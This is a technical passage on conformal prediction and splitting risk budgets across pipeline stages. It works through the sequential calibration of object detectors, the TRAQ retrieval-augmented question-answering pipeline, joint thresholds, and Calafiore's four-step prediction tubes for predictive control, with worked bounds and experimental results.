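Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, avoid the correction over a grid by setting the thresholds one after another. They build on conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to average losses. For a single threshold λ and losses between 0 and 1, it chooses the least cautious value for which

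[L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i and α is the limit. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. The method requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss.

The detector has a confidence threshold, a margin that enlarges every box, and a threshold that sets the size of the label sets. The confidence threshold comes first because it determines which boxes exist. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that calibrating only the margin, with the confidence threshold fixed, cannot help on an image with no detections. In an earlier study of railway signals, this problem made the target unattainable for two of three pretrained detectors.

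The team then calibrates the margin and the label sets separately, given the confidence threshold. Because the team chose this threshold using the same images, those images are no longer quite comparable with a new one. Andéol and colleagues solve this by computing two confidence thresholds, one assuming the worst loss on the next image and the other assuming no loss. The threshold the team would have chosen if it had known the next image's loss lies between them. The team uses the stricter threshold, which keeps fewer boxes, to calibrate the margin and the label sets, and uses the other in operation. Keeping more boxes should only reduce the losses, so both choices are conservative.

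The guarantee is marginal, so it has no separate confidence level. It requires the limits for location and labels to be slightly higher than the limit for confidence, because no margin or label set can correct for an object that has no box.

For a joint claim, the two limits add up. If the average loss is at most 5% for location and 5% for labels, the larger of the two losses averages at most 10%. Including the confidence loss would add its limit too. Andéol and colleagues stress that the team must choose how to divide the total before it sees the calibration data. The next section covers a method that chooses the shares of ε by optimisation.

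The experiments also used MS-COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and the detectors DETR and YOLOv8. With limits of 2% for confidence and 5% each for location and labels, the best runs with DETR had a joint loss between 8.3% and 10.0%, so adding the limits was sometimes slightly conservative. A few losses were just above their limits, such as 5.1% instead of 5%, which a marginal guarantee allows. For a yes-or-no loss with a 5% limit and 2,500 calibration images, about half of calibrations give a threshold whose true violation probability is above 5%, and about one in twenty gives more than 5.7%. The two-layer claim would therefore be 5.7% at 95% confidence. The difference was much larger in the earlier example with 99 calibration errors, where a marginal 1% became 3%.

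Meeting the limits did not ensure useful output. To compute a loss, the method must pair every real object with one detection, and the pairing rule strongly affected how useful the output was. The table shows the best results for each rule at the 10% joint limit. Box size is the average factor by which the boxes grew in length, so 1.06 means about 6% longer. MS-COCO has 80 labels.

| How the method paired objects with detections | Box size | Labels per box |
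|---|---|---|
| Closest box edges | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability of the true label | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| A mixture of the two | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| A standard overlap measure | 29.1 | 46.8 |

Pairing by location gives tight boxes, but the nearest box may have the wrong label, so the label sets must grow to include the right one. Pairing by label keeps the label sets small but requires larger boxes. Every row meets the guarantee, but only the mixture gives both boxes and label sets of a moderate size.

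The pairing also breaks the assumption that keeping more boxes never increases the loss, because an extra box can replace a better one as a real object's partner. Andéol and colleagues substitute a slightly larger loss that never rises as boxes are added, which preserves the guarantee but makes the boxes and label sets bigger. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) removes the requirement, but its guarantee is looser when the method for choosing the thresholds is less stable.

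When one threshold controls every loss and a more cautious value never increases any of them, the team can calibrate the threshold separately for each property and use the most cautious result. For the marginal guarantee, this is the counterpart to using the largest p-value. Each loss is then no higher than it would be at its property's own threshold, so all the limits hold together. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) notes that this rule is valid for any number of properties. The detector's three thresholds don't fit this pattern, so it needs the sequential method.

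In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025) also set thresholds in sequence, for filters that check a language model's answers. They argue that Learn then Test can be too conservative because of its multiple-testing correction over the grid, and their method uses the known order of the filters to come close to each limit. Like the detector method, it controls average losses and gives no separate confidence level.

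Learn then Test still has an important advantage for detectors because it can limit false detections. Removing boxes reduces false detections but increases missed objects, so neither keeping more boxes nor keeping fewer is always the cautious choice. Sequential calibration requires one choice to be consistently cautious, and Andéol and colleagues report that their method generally fails for this kind of loss. With DETR, their confidence step kept an average of 26.4 boxes per image to ensure that 98% of images had at least as many boxes as real objects. Some of these boxes matched no object. In one photograph, the detector found two zebras and added a third box around both. A driver-assistance system that brakes for false detections would also need a limit on them.

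Both kinds of guarantee are averages over the conditions in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors may fall in one group of images, such as those with poor lighting. A team can calibrate separately for each condition, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that the guarantee becomes uninformative when a condition has few data points. If a team finds no violations in 1,000 images spread evenly over ten conditions, it can claim with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.30% overall, but for any one condition it can claim only that the probability is at most 3.0%.

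## A question-answering pipeline with two calibrated stages

A question-answering system often runs two models in a row. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection such as Wikipedia for passages relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer can be wrong because the retriever missed the relevant passage or the language model answered incorrectly despite having it. In *TRAQ*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2023) present what they describe as the first end-to-end guarantee for such a pipeline. TRAQ returns a set of answers that contains a correct one at a chosen rate. A violation is a question for which the set contains no correct answer.

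### Calibrating passages and answers

The retriever scores each passage by its similarity to the question. TRAQ calibrates on questions for which annotators have marked the most relevant passage. Suppose there are 300 such questions and the retriever's allowance, α_Ret, is 5%. The team sorts the scores of the 300 marked passages from most to least similar and uses the 286th as the threshold. For N questions, the position is (N + 1)(1 − α_Ret), rounded up. For a new question, the retriever returns every passage that scores at or above the threshold. The score of the new question's relevant passage is equally likely to take any of the 301 possible ranks, so the returned set contains this passage with probability at least 286/301, just over 95%.

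TRAQ scores answers differently, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. It samples 30 responses from the model for the same question and passage, then groups them by meaning. An answer's score is the share of the 30 responses in its group, so the method works without access to the model's internal probabilities. For calibration, TRAQ gives the model the marked passage and uses the scores of the correct answers to set a second threshold, with the allowance α_LLM. If this threshold were 10%, the answer set would include every group with at least three responses.

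### Why the union contains a correct answer

TRAQ builds an answer set for every passage that the retriever returned and combines these sets into one. The combined set can lack a correct answer only in two cases:

- the retriever did not return the relevant passage, which has probability at most α_Ret;
- the answer set for the relevant passage contains no correct answer, which has probability at most α_LLM.

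By the union bound, the violation probability is at most α_Ret + α_LLM, even if both models tend to fail on the same questions.

The basic rule had difficulty with modules tested on perfect inputs, such as a planner tested on exact distances. TRAQ also calibrates its language model on perfect inputs, the marked passages. The guarantee still carries over because in operation the model processes every returned passage, including the relevant one. The answer sets for the other passages have no guarantee, but they can only add answers to the union. Processing every passage takes a lot of computing time. The retriever typically returned around 15 passages, which means about 450 responses per question.

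Both allowances are marginal, so the pipeline has a single budget, α = α_Ret + α_LLM, and no confidence level.

### The version with a confidence level

An appendix to the TRAQ paper gives a two-layer version, in which each stage receives half of δ. TRAQ replaces the fixed rank with the largest count k for which a retriever that misses the relevant passage with probability α_Ret would miss k or fewer of the calibration passages with probability at most δ/2. It then uses the highest threshold that excludes no more than k marked passages, and sets the answer threshold the same way. Each threshold is too strict in at most a fraction δ/2 of calibrations, so with confidence 1 − δ neither is too strict and the violation probability is at most α.

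With 300 questions, a 5% allowance per stage and δ = 10%, k is 8, whereas the marginal rule allows 14 misses. Halving δ accounts for only one of the six misses between them, because k would be 9 if each stage used the full δ.

Fixing the allowances in advance avoided splitting δ for modules with fixed limits, but δ must still be split here because TRAQ computes both thresholds from the data.

### Choosing the split

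Any split of α fixed in advance gives the same guarantee, but the split affects how many answers the user has to read. A smaller α_Ret makes the retriever return more passages, and a smaller α_LLM adds more answers for each passage. TRAQ looks for a good split by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to compute. It tries a split on a separate set of optimisation questions, measures the average number of distinct answers, and updates a statistical model that predicts this number for untried splits. It then uses the predictions to choose the next split. After a fixed number of rounds, TRAQ takes the best split and computes the final thresholds on the calibration questions.

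The optimisation questions must be separate from the calibration questions. Otherwise, if the calibration questions happen to be easy at one split, the thresholds for that split come out too strict, its answer sets look small, and the search selects it. The proof of coverage also fails, because the new question's score is equally likely to take any rank only if the procedure treats the new question and the calibration questions alike. It does not if the calibration questions also determined the split.

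Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, study how much coverage this can cost. They combine several prediction sets for the same quantity instead of a chain of stages, but they divide α among the sets with the same union bound. If the team chooses the split on the calibration data, coverage is at least 1 − α minus a term of order

√(log(Kn)/n),

where K is the number of sets and n the number of calibration points. For K = 2 and n = 300 the square root is 0.15. The theorem does not specify the constant in front of it, so it offers little assurance for an allowance of 10%. The loss was much smaller in simulations with 100 to 600 points. Coverage fell slightly short in two of three settings, and the shortfall shrank as n grew.

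Two variants restore exact coverage without a confidence layer. One uses separate data for the split, as TRAQ does. The other keeps all the data together and, for each possible answer, adds that answer to the calibration set as if it were the true one and repeats the search. This treats the new case like the others, but going through every possible answer is impractical for free text.

A team that wants a confidence layer can also use a guarantee that holds for every possible allowance at once, then choose the allowance afterwards. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) does this with a confidence band around the whole distribution of scores, but the band is wide when there is little data. The simplest version, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, has a margin of 7 percentage points for 300 questions at 95% confidence, which is more than a stage's entire 5%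 allowance. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) corrects the threshold after a choice among several predictors, but its guarantee for held-out calibration data also requires that the choice not depend on those data.

### Results with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2

Li and colleagues tested TRAQ on three general question sets and on BioASQ, a biomedical one. They took 1,000 questions from each, using 300 for calibration, 300 for optimisation and 400 for testing, and ran every experiment with five random seeds. The language models were GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, both from 2023. The table shows the average number of distinct answers per question for GPT-3.5 at a coverage target of 90%. The two-layer version has 90% confidence.

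| Questions | Marginal, no optimisation | Marginal, optimised split | Two-layer, no optimisation | Two-layer, optimised split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 10.3 | 8.9 | 21.3 | 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 12.2 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| SQuAD-1 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 25.9 | 21.3 |

They report that optimising the split made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at targets of 80% and 90%, across both language models. At lower targets it usually made little difference. For GPT-3.5 at the two higher targets, the published sizes imply an average reduction of about 10% in the marginal version and 17% in the two-layer version. The confidence layer had a larger effect in the opposite direction, increasing the sets by between 22% and 83% with optimised splits at the 90% target.

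The 16.2% saving was measured on two models from 2023 and could be quite different with current ones. Model quality affects the size of the sets but not their coverage. For Llama-2 on TriviaQA, a 90% target required an average of 118 distinct answers per question.

Coverage usually exceeded its target because the model sometimes answered correctly from a passage other than the marked one. But the correctness test was lenient. It accepted any response whose word-overlap score with the annotated answer was above 0.3, so "Dylan Sprouse" would pass when the annotated answer was "Dylan and Cole Sprouse".

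### Questions the pipeline cannot answer

The guarantee assumes that the relevant passage is among the 20 the retriever considers and that the 30 responses to that passage include a correct answer. The experiments used only questions that met both conditions. On BioASQ's test questions, the retriever found the relevant passage for 75.7%, so the first condition alone would exclude about a quarter. A 90% guarantee for the rest therefore guarantees coverage for only 68% of all questions. A deployed system cannot filter its users' questions this way, because the check requires knowing the answer.

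A partial remedy in an appendix adds "I do not know" to the set when the language model probably cannot answer. A classifier predicts this from the question and its relevant passage, and with GPT-3.5 it was right for 95% of test questions. TRAQ calibrates the classifier's threshold on questions that the model got wrong, so that the set includes "I do not know" for at least 1 − α of such questions. For questions that the model can answer, the set contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. Each question belongs to only one of these two groups, so the error allowances are not summed and the overall rate is also at least 1 − α. The remedy still assumes that the retriever finds the relevant passage, and it does not limit how often "I do not know" appears alongside the answers to questions that the model can answer.

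*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, a later paper by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), measures the problem instead of filtering it out. It estimates the lowest violation probability that any selection from the sampled answers could achieve. If 60 of 300 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among their samples, this minimum is about 20%, so a 90% coverage target cannot be met. For violation targets above the minimum, the guarantee is marginal.

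*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the "can't answer" option to systems that retrieve and reason over several turns. The method stops early when the sampled answers agree closely enough. It divides α among the turns, because each turn is another chance to stop too soon, and chooses the shares by grid search on held-out data. This guarantee has no confidence layer either.

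### Calibrating on the joint event

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) avoids splitting α by giving all stages one common threshold. All the scores are within the threshold exactly when the largest one is, so conformal prediction on the largest score covers all stages together at the full α. Reactor analysts do something similar when they keep only the largest ratio of an output to its limit.

The table shows how many calibration questions may fall outside the thresholds under each approach, for two stages, 300 calibration questions and a total α of 10%. The two-layer column uses 90% confidence.

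| Calibration | Marginal | Two-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, 5% per stage | 14 per stage | 8 per stage |
| One joint threshold, 10% | 29 in total | 22 in total |

In the marginal version, the joint threshold gains almost nothing unless the stages miss some of the same questions, because separate thresholds already allow 14 misses per stage, or 28 in total. In the two-layer version, it gains even without this overlap, allowing 22 misses against 16, because separate thresholds need a safety margin for each stage.

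A common threshold requires scores on the same scale. TRAQ's similarities and response shares are on different scales, but a team could first convert each score to its rank among the optimisation questions. The joint method also needs calibration questions with the correct output marked for every stage.

PASC's own coverage guarantee is marginal. Kotte tested it on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns each a type, with 1,000 calibration sentences and 500 test sentences. At α = 10%, PASC covered all three stages in 96.4% of test sentences, compared with 93.4% for Bonferroni splitting and 86.5% for calibrating each stage at 10%. The average set size was 1.083 for all three methods.

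These figures are weak evidence for the method. A joint threshold should come closer to 90% than a split does, and Kotte's theorem limits PASC's coverage to 90.1% here. Many tied scores could explain why the measured coverage was higher, because the limit holds only without ties. At α = 20%, coverage was 76.6%, below the guaranteed 80%. The calibration and test sentences may also have differed. At α = 10%, the first stage alone covered 86.0% of the test sentences, but it covered 90.2% on average when Kotte pooled the sentences and divided them at random.

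A more serious problem is that Kotte defines the scores as each model's confidence in its own top prediction, whereas the theorem needs the score of the correct output. A confident but wrong prediction would count as covered. The argument for the joint event still holds, but the experiment does not show how often the pipeline was right.

### Choosing between stages with a confidence layer

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, combine a data-driven choice with a two-layer guarantee. Their pipelines predict numbers. One forecasts supply-chain indicators for the car industry, then uses them to predict used-car prices. The downstream error is the second model's error when it receives the true intermediate value. The upstream error is the change in the size of the final error when the second model receives the first model's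 prediction instead. The total error never exceeds their sum. If the team calibrates the two errors with allowances c and d and adds the results to get the margin of the prediction interval, coverage is at least 1 − c − d. This is the same marginal union bound as in TRAQ.

They then multiply each calibrated error by a weight between 0 and 1 and test a list of weight pairs on separate data with Learn then Test. In each test they count how often the final interval misses the true value, so they don't have to split ε between the stages. With confidence 1 − δ, every accepted pair has coverage of at least 1 − α − τ. The tolerance τ makes the intervals narrower but weakens the guarantee. In the experiments τ was often 5 percentage points, which turns a 90% target into an 85% guarantee. If no pair passes, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models need retraining.

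The same step would work for TRAQ. A team could use the optimisation questions to pick 20 pairs of thresholds, then count each pair's misses, which are the calibration questions whose final answer set contains no correct answer. With 300 calibration questions, α = δ = 10% and Bonferroni splitting over the 20 pairs, a pair would be accepted if it had at most 16 misses, and the team could use the accepted pair with the smallest sets. Correct answers that the model found in other passages would count as correct. The method would also remain valid without filtering, because questions that the pipeline cannot answer would count as misses.

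## A four-step prediction tube calibrated on one data set

A predictive controller uses a model to forecast how a system will respond to a plan over the next few steps, then chooses the best plan whose forecast stays within the limits. The forecasts are never exact, so the controller needs an error margin for each step. For example, a driver-assistance system could forecast the gap to the car ahead and keep each forecast above the minimum gap by at least that step's margin. Together the margins form a tube around the forecast. A violation occurs when the real trajectory leaves the tube at any step.

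Calafiore applies the basic modular rule to a four-step prediction tube, treating each step as a module and adding up the steps' violation probabilities. All the margins come from the same 120 calibration tasks.

### The system and its model

The example is a simulation with one input and one output. At each step, the new output is 0.78 times the old output, plus 0.35 times the input, plus 0.12 times the product of the two, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. The prediction model has nearly the right values for the first two coefficients but lacks the product term, so its errors come partly from the noise and partly from the missing term. About 78% of the error at one step carries over to the next.

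Each task has a random starting output and four random inputs. The model forecasts the four outputs, which gives one error per step. To set the margin for a step, Calafiore sorts the 120 errors at that step by size, discards the r largest and uses the largest of the rest. A larger r gives a narrower margin and a higher violation probability.

### The law behind each margin

Let m be the number of tasks, and let Q be the error size that a share ε of all possible tasks exceed at a given step. The margin's violation probability is above ε exactly when the margin lies below Q. The margin is the (r + 1)th largest error, so this happens when at most r of the m errors exceed Q. Each error does so independently with probability ε, which gives

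δ = Σ C(m, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, r.

This is the Clopper–Pearson equation, with discarded errors in place of observed violations. Across calibrations, the violation probability follows a Beta(r + 1, m − r) distribution, whose mean is (r + 1)/(m + 1). This holds for any continuous error distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method uses only the ranks of the errors, so each error can be replaced by the share of tasks with a smaller error, which is uniform between 0 and 1. If errors can tie, the margin is at least as safe as the Beta distribution implies.

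For r = 0, ε = 4% and m = 120, the sum has one term, 0.96¹²⁰. Its natural logarithm is 120 × (−0.0408) = −4.90, so δ is 0.0075. The table shows this step and the other three for one of Calafiore's tubes.

| Step | Errors discarded | ε | δ | Average violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4% | 0.75% | 0.83% |
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 1.55% | 1.65% |
| 3 | 2 | 6% | 2.25% | 2.48% |
| 4 | 3 | 7% | 2.81% | 3.31% |
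| Total | 6 | 22% | 7.36% | 8.26% |

A marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), its tail describes how often a team draws an unfavourable calibration set. In the earlier example with 99 calibration errors, the violation probability averages 1% but has a 4.9% chance (0.97⁹⁹) of exceeding 3%.

A team can use the law to choose the size of the calibration set, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does. If the team collects 1,299 errors and discards the 12 largest, the failure probability still averages 1% but exceeds 1.5% in fewer than one calibration in twenty.

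The Beta law requires independent tasks. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, but the two-layer guarantee can fail under that weaker condition. Calafiore describes his tube's calibration sample as exchangeable, which is not quite enough, but his numbers are valid because his simulated tasks are independent. The four errors within one task can depend on one another in any way.

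### Three ways to share 22%

Calafiore compares three allocations, which divide the same 22% risk budget and six discarded errors differently across the steps. For each allocation, he drew 1,000 calibration sets and tested every resulting tube on 5,000 fresh tasks.

| Allocation | Errors discarded at steps 1 to 4 | ε at steps 1 to 4 | Confidence in the 22% bound | Measured violation probability, average |
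|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing risk | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| Uniform risk | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5.5% each | 91.0% | 6.1% |
| Decreasing risk | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 92.6% | 6.3% |

The tube depends only on the numbers of discarded errors, and the εᵢ affect only its guarantee. The uniform allocation has lower confidence because steps 3 and 4 discard more errors than steps 1 and 2 but get the same ε. With 5%, 5%, 6% and 6% instead, the same tube would have 92.4% confidence for the same total ε.

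The allocation strongly affects the controller. Calafiore starts the system at an output of 0.1 and looks for the largest constant input that keeps every forecast plus its margin below 0.7.

| Allocation | Average input | Average final output | Average probability of exceeding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing risk | 0.349 | 0.419 | 1.74% |
| Uniform risk | 0.333 | 0.400 | 1.23% |
| Decreasing risk | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.25% |

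With a constant positive input the output climbs, so the fourth step usually limits the plan. The model's fourth forecast is about 0.04 plus the input, which implies a fourth-step margin of roughly 0.31 under the increasing risk allocation and 0.43 under the decreasing one. The decreasing allocation allows no discards at that step, so the most extreme of the 120 tasks sets the margin. Its controller uses about a third less input than the increasing allocation's controller and exceeds the limit about one seventh as often.

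All three probabilities are far below 22%, partly because the tube also counts errors in the harmless direction and at steps where the output is not close to the limit. However, the 22% bound does not formally cover this plan, because it applies to tasks with random starting outputs and random inputs, whereas the controller chooses the largest input that the margins allow. This plan is an easy case because the missing product term adds an error of only 0.017 near an output of 0.4 and an input of 0.35. At an output of 2 and an input of 1, it would add 0.24, three times the standard deviation of the noise. A controller that often worked in that region could violate the tube more often than the bound allows.

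### Three figures for one tube

The tube with increasing risk now has three different figures for the probability that a trajectory leaves it.

| Figure | Source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 22% at 92.6% confidence | Basic rule with a Beta law for each step | At least 92.6% of calibration sets give a tube that at most 22% of new trajectories leave |
| 8.3% | Sum of (r + 1)/(m + 1) over the steps, or 10/121 | Upper bound on the violation probability averaged over all calibration sets |
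| 6.2% | Simulation | Estimate of that average for this system |

Most of the difference between 8.3% and 6.2% comes from overlap between failures at different steps. If the errors at the four steps were independent, the average would be 8.0%. Because errors carry over, a trajectory that leaves the tube at one step often leaves it at the next and is counted twice in the sum.

The larger gap, between 8.3% and 22%, comes from the confidence layer under the basic rule. Each εᵢ allows for an unlucky calibration at its own step, so their sum covers the case where calibration is unlucky at all four. In the simulation, 90% of calibration sets gave a violation probability of at most 9.3%, and 99% gave at most 12.9%.

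The 6.2% carries no guarantee. Calafiore could measure it because he could simulate five million new tasks, but a team with only 120 recorded tasks could not.

The 8.3% guarantee is valid for any exchangeable data, but it bounds only the average violation probability and gives little information about any one calibration. At most 37.5% of calibration sets can have a violation probability above 22%, because a larger share would push the average above 8.3%. The bound on the average therefore gives the 22% bound a confidence of only about 62%, whereas the Beta laws give 92.6%.

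Vovk derived a better conversion, which *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes as adding a computable correction to the marginal rate. The simplest correction, √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), is too large when violations are rare. At 99.25% confidence, it would raise the first step's rate from 0.83% to 15.1%, whereas the exact distribution gives 4%.

### From two numbers to one

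Sometimes a team has to state a single violation probability, averaged over both the calibration data and the new case. This average follows from a two-layer guarantee. In a share of at least 1 − δ of calibrations, the violation probability is at most ε. In the others it could be as high as 1. The average is therefore at most

ε + δ(1 − ε), which is less than ε + δ.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) states the same result in terms of coverage, which is at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε), and reports that coverage in practice is often much higher.

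For the tube, ε + δ is 29.4%, and the slightly sharper formula gives 27.7%. Both are valid bounds, but the marginal bound for the same tube is 8.3%, and the measured average is 6.2%. The conversion is loose because it assumes that all trajectories leave the tube after a bad calibration, and that the violation probability is exactly 22% after a good one. A bad calibration normally misses its target only slightly.

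Choosing ε and δ better would not help much either. For the first step alone, the smallest ε + δ that the 120 tasks support is 4.7%, while the actual average failure probability is 0.83%. A team that needs one number should compute (r + 1)/(m + 1) directly if it still has the calibration data, and use ε + δ only if it has just the certificate.

### Sharing the calibration set

All four margins depend on the same 120 tasks, so an unrepresentative sample can make several of them too narrow at once. The union bound over calibrations allows for this, because the probability that at least one margin is too narrow is at most the sum of the four values of δ, which is at most 7.36%, whether or not the errors occur together.

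Collecting 120 separate tasks for each step would make the mistakes independent, so the confidence levels could be multiplied. This would raise the confidence from 92.6% to 92.8% but require four times as many tasks. A team with 480 tasks would do better to use all of them for every step. With the same numbers of discarded errors, the bound would fall from 22% to about 5.6% at the same confidence, although the margins would be wider because each would come from a more extreme error.

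As with TRAQ's split of α, the team has to choose the allocation without looking at the calibration errors.

Independence between the prediction steps would also change little. With 5.5% per step, the bound would fall from 22% to 1 − 0.945⁴, or 20.3%, or the team could keep the 22% total and raise the allowance per step from 5.5% to 6.0%. But the errors in this example are clearly dependent.

### A tighter claim for the same tube

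A later paper, *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026), treats leaving the tube as one event for the whole trajectory. Its theorem depends on how many calibration trajectories can determine the tube. In the four-step example, the first margin depends on the trajectory with the largest error at step 1, the second on the two with the largest errors at step 2, and so on, so at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 different trajectories determine the tube.

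A new trajectory leaves the tube only if it would rank among these extremes at some step. The theorem implies that the violation probability of the whole tube is no worse than a Beta(10, 111) distribution. The mean of that distribution is 10/121, the marginal figure again, but the theorem also gives its tail:

δ = Σ C(120, j) εʲ (1 − ε)¹²⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, 9.

At the same 92.6% confidence, ε falls from 22% to 12.1%. The margins are unchanged, and the proof allows any dependence between steps. The bound improves because the proof accounts for one event instead of four, much as joint counting improved the reactor calculations. All three allocations have the same bound because each involves at most ten trajectories.

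The team cannot put seven into this formula, which would lower the result to 9.1%, on the grounds that the tube excludes at most six calibration trajectories. The seventh trajectory sets a single threshold that discards six, so that count is valid only when one score determines the whole tube. The team also cannot choose the number from its data, for example by using six after finding that the extremes at the four steps come from six different trajectories. Calafiore warns against both choices because the formula requires a number that holds for every possible calibration set.

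### Calibrating the largest error over the horizon

The team can get the lower count by scoring each trajectory by its largest error over the four steps. Setting one threshold on this score and discarding the six worst trajectories gives a bound of 9.1% at 92.6% confidence. A trajectory with large errors at all four steps counts as only one discard. Kotte's joint threshold for text pipelines uses the same idea.

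In his first paper, Calafiore compared the modular tubes with a joint tube calibrated in this way to the same total budget, and reported that the joint tube was slightly tighter. A larger gain may be possible, because a claimed failure probability of 22% at 92.6% confidence would allow the joint method to discard 19 of the 120 trajectories, while the modular tubes exclude at most six.

The joint method gives every step the same margin. Errors usually grow along the horizon, so the later steps determine the threshold and the early margins are wider than necessary. The modular rule lets the engineer choose at which steps to be more cautious.

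Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* by multiplying each step's error by a weight before taking the maximum. A step with a small weight gets a wide margin. They choose the weights that minimise the threshold on one set of trajectories, then calibrate on another. In tests on predicted pedestrian paths and the altitude of a simulated F-16, their regions were much smaller than those from splitting the allowance among the steps. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) instead rescales each step's error by a rolling average of squared errors, so that later steps do not dominate.

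Setting the weights requires additional data, and computing the joint score requires complete trajectories. A team with 120 errors for step 1 from one source and 120 for step 4 from another can use the modular rule but cannot compute a maximum over steps. Changing the requirement at one step also means recalibrating the whole tube.

### How much the controller gains

Calafiore measured the benefit on a simulated linear system with a position and a velocity, predicted over 15 steps. He used 2,500 trajectories to find a typical error size for each step and component, another 2,500 to calibrate the largest rescaled error, and 80,000 to test the result. Discarding 100 calibration trajectories certifies a violation probability of at most 4.7% with 95% confidence. The comparison tube had a separate margin for each step and component, 30 in total, and used Bonferroni splitting to give each one a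 thirtieth of a 5% budget.

The table shows how the results change with the share of the main disturbance that is common to all 15 steps.

| Common share of the disturbance | Violations, joint tube | Violations, split budget | Reduction in average cross-section from joint calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 31% |
| 60% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 45% |
| 95% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 66% |

As the errors become more dependent, the split budget leaves more of the allowed failure probability unused, while the joint tube stays fairly close to its certified level.

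The smaller joint tube improved the controller only slightly. With a common share of 85%, its average cross-section was 55% smaller than that of the split-budget tube, but the control cost was only 0.7% higher with the split budget. With the joint tube, the controller could start from 407 of 475 tested states, compared with 395 with the split budget. One reason the gain was small is that Calafiore had to widen the joint tube so that a feasible plan at one step would still lead to a feasible plan at the next. Neither controller broke a limit in 40 runs.

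Linear systems also avoid the earlier problem of a plan that differs from the calibration tasks, because their prediction error depends only on the disturbances and not on the plan. A team can therefore compute error trajectories from recorded disturbances and use them for any plan, but only if the distribution of the disturbances stays the same.

The certificate covers one prediction horizon, but a controller makes a new plan at every step. The union bound over T plans multiplies ε by T and leaves δ unchanged, as with repeated use in the Markov models. Calafiore's simulated runs had 35 steps, and 35 × 4.7% is more than 100%, so the certificate gives no useful bound for a complete run. If he had discarded no trajectories, the same 2,500 would have certified a failure probability of at most 0.12% per plan and 4.2% over 35 plans at 95% confidence, but with a wider tube. For longer operation,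 he suggests adding a backup controller that keeps the system safe under the worst physically possible disturbances, and switching to it whenever a trajectory leaves the tube.

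## Emergency braking and a drone certified from mixed evidence

Calafiore's tube was based on one kind of evidence, a set of simulated tasks. A company certifying a whole vehicle usually has several kinds. It can prove facts about its own control code, test a neural network in simulation, and rely on a supplier's specification for a radar. ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, combines such evidence into one claim about the whole system. It builds on Scenic, a programming language in which engineers describe random scenes for a simulator.

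### Contracts and the evidence for them

Each component has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The contract holds on a trip if the guarantee is true or the assumption is false. For example, the contract for a laser distance sensor assumes no rain or snow and guarantees readings within 0.1 metres of the truth. On a rainy trip, the contract holds whatever the sensor reports.

Contracts let separate teams build components and know in advance that the assembled system will meet its requirement (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023, *Pacti*). ScenicProver uses the Pacti software to work out which contract an assembly satisfies. Where the software can't do this, the engineer supplies a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

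ScenicProver has three kinds of verification procedure. Each takes a confidence level c and returns a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds. This is a two-layer guarantee with ε = 1 − p and δ = 1 − c.

- Testing simulates random trips, counts those on which the contract holds, and returns the Clopper–Pearson bound at confidence c.
- Proof returns 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. An accepted proof covers every trip, so it uses none of the risk budget or the confidence budget.
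- Assumption returns a figure that the engineer enters, for instance from a supplier's data sheet.

### Products and sums of confidence levels

Suppose the procedures for two contracts return p₁ at confidence c₁ and p₂ at confidence c₂. ScenicProver then claims that both contracts hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂.

The violation probabilities 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ add as in the basic rule, but the product c₁c₂ is valid only if the evidence for the two contracts is independent, which Vin and colleagues assume. However, their tool can count one simulation run as evidence for every contract on the components in it, so two tested contracts can share all their runs.

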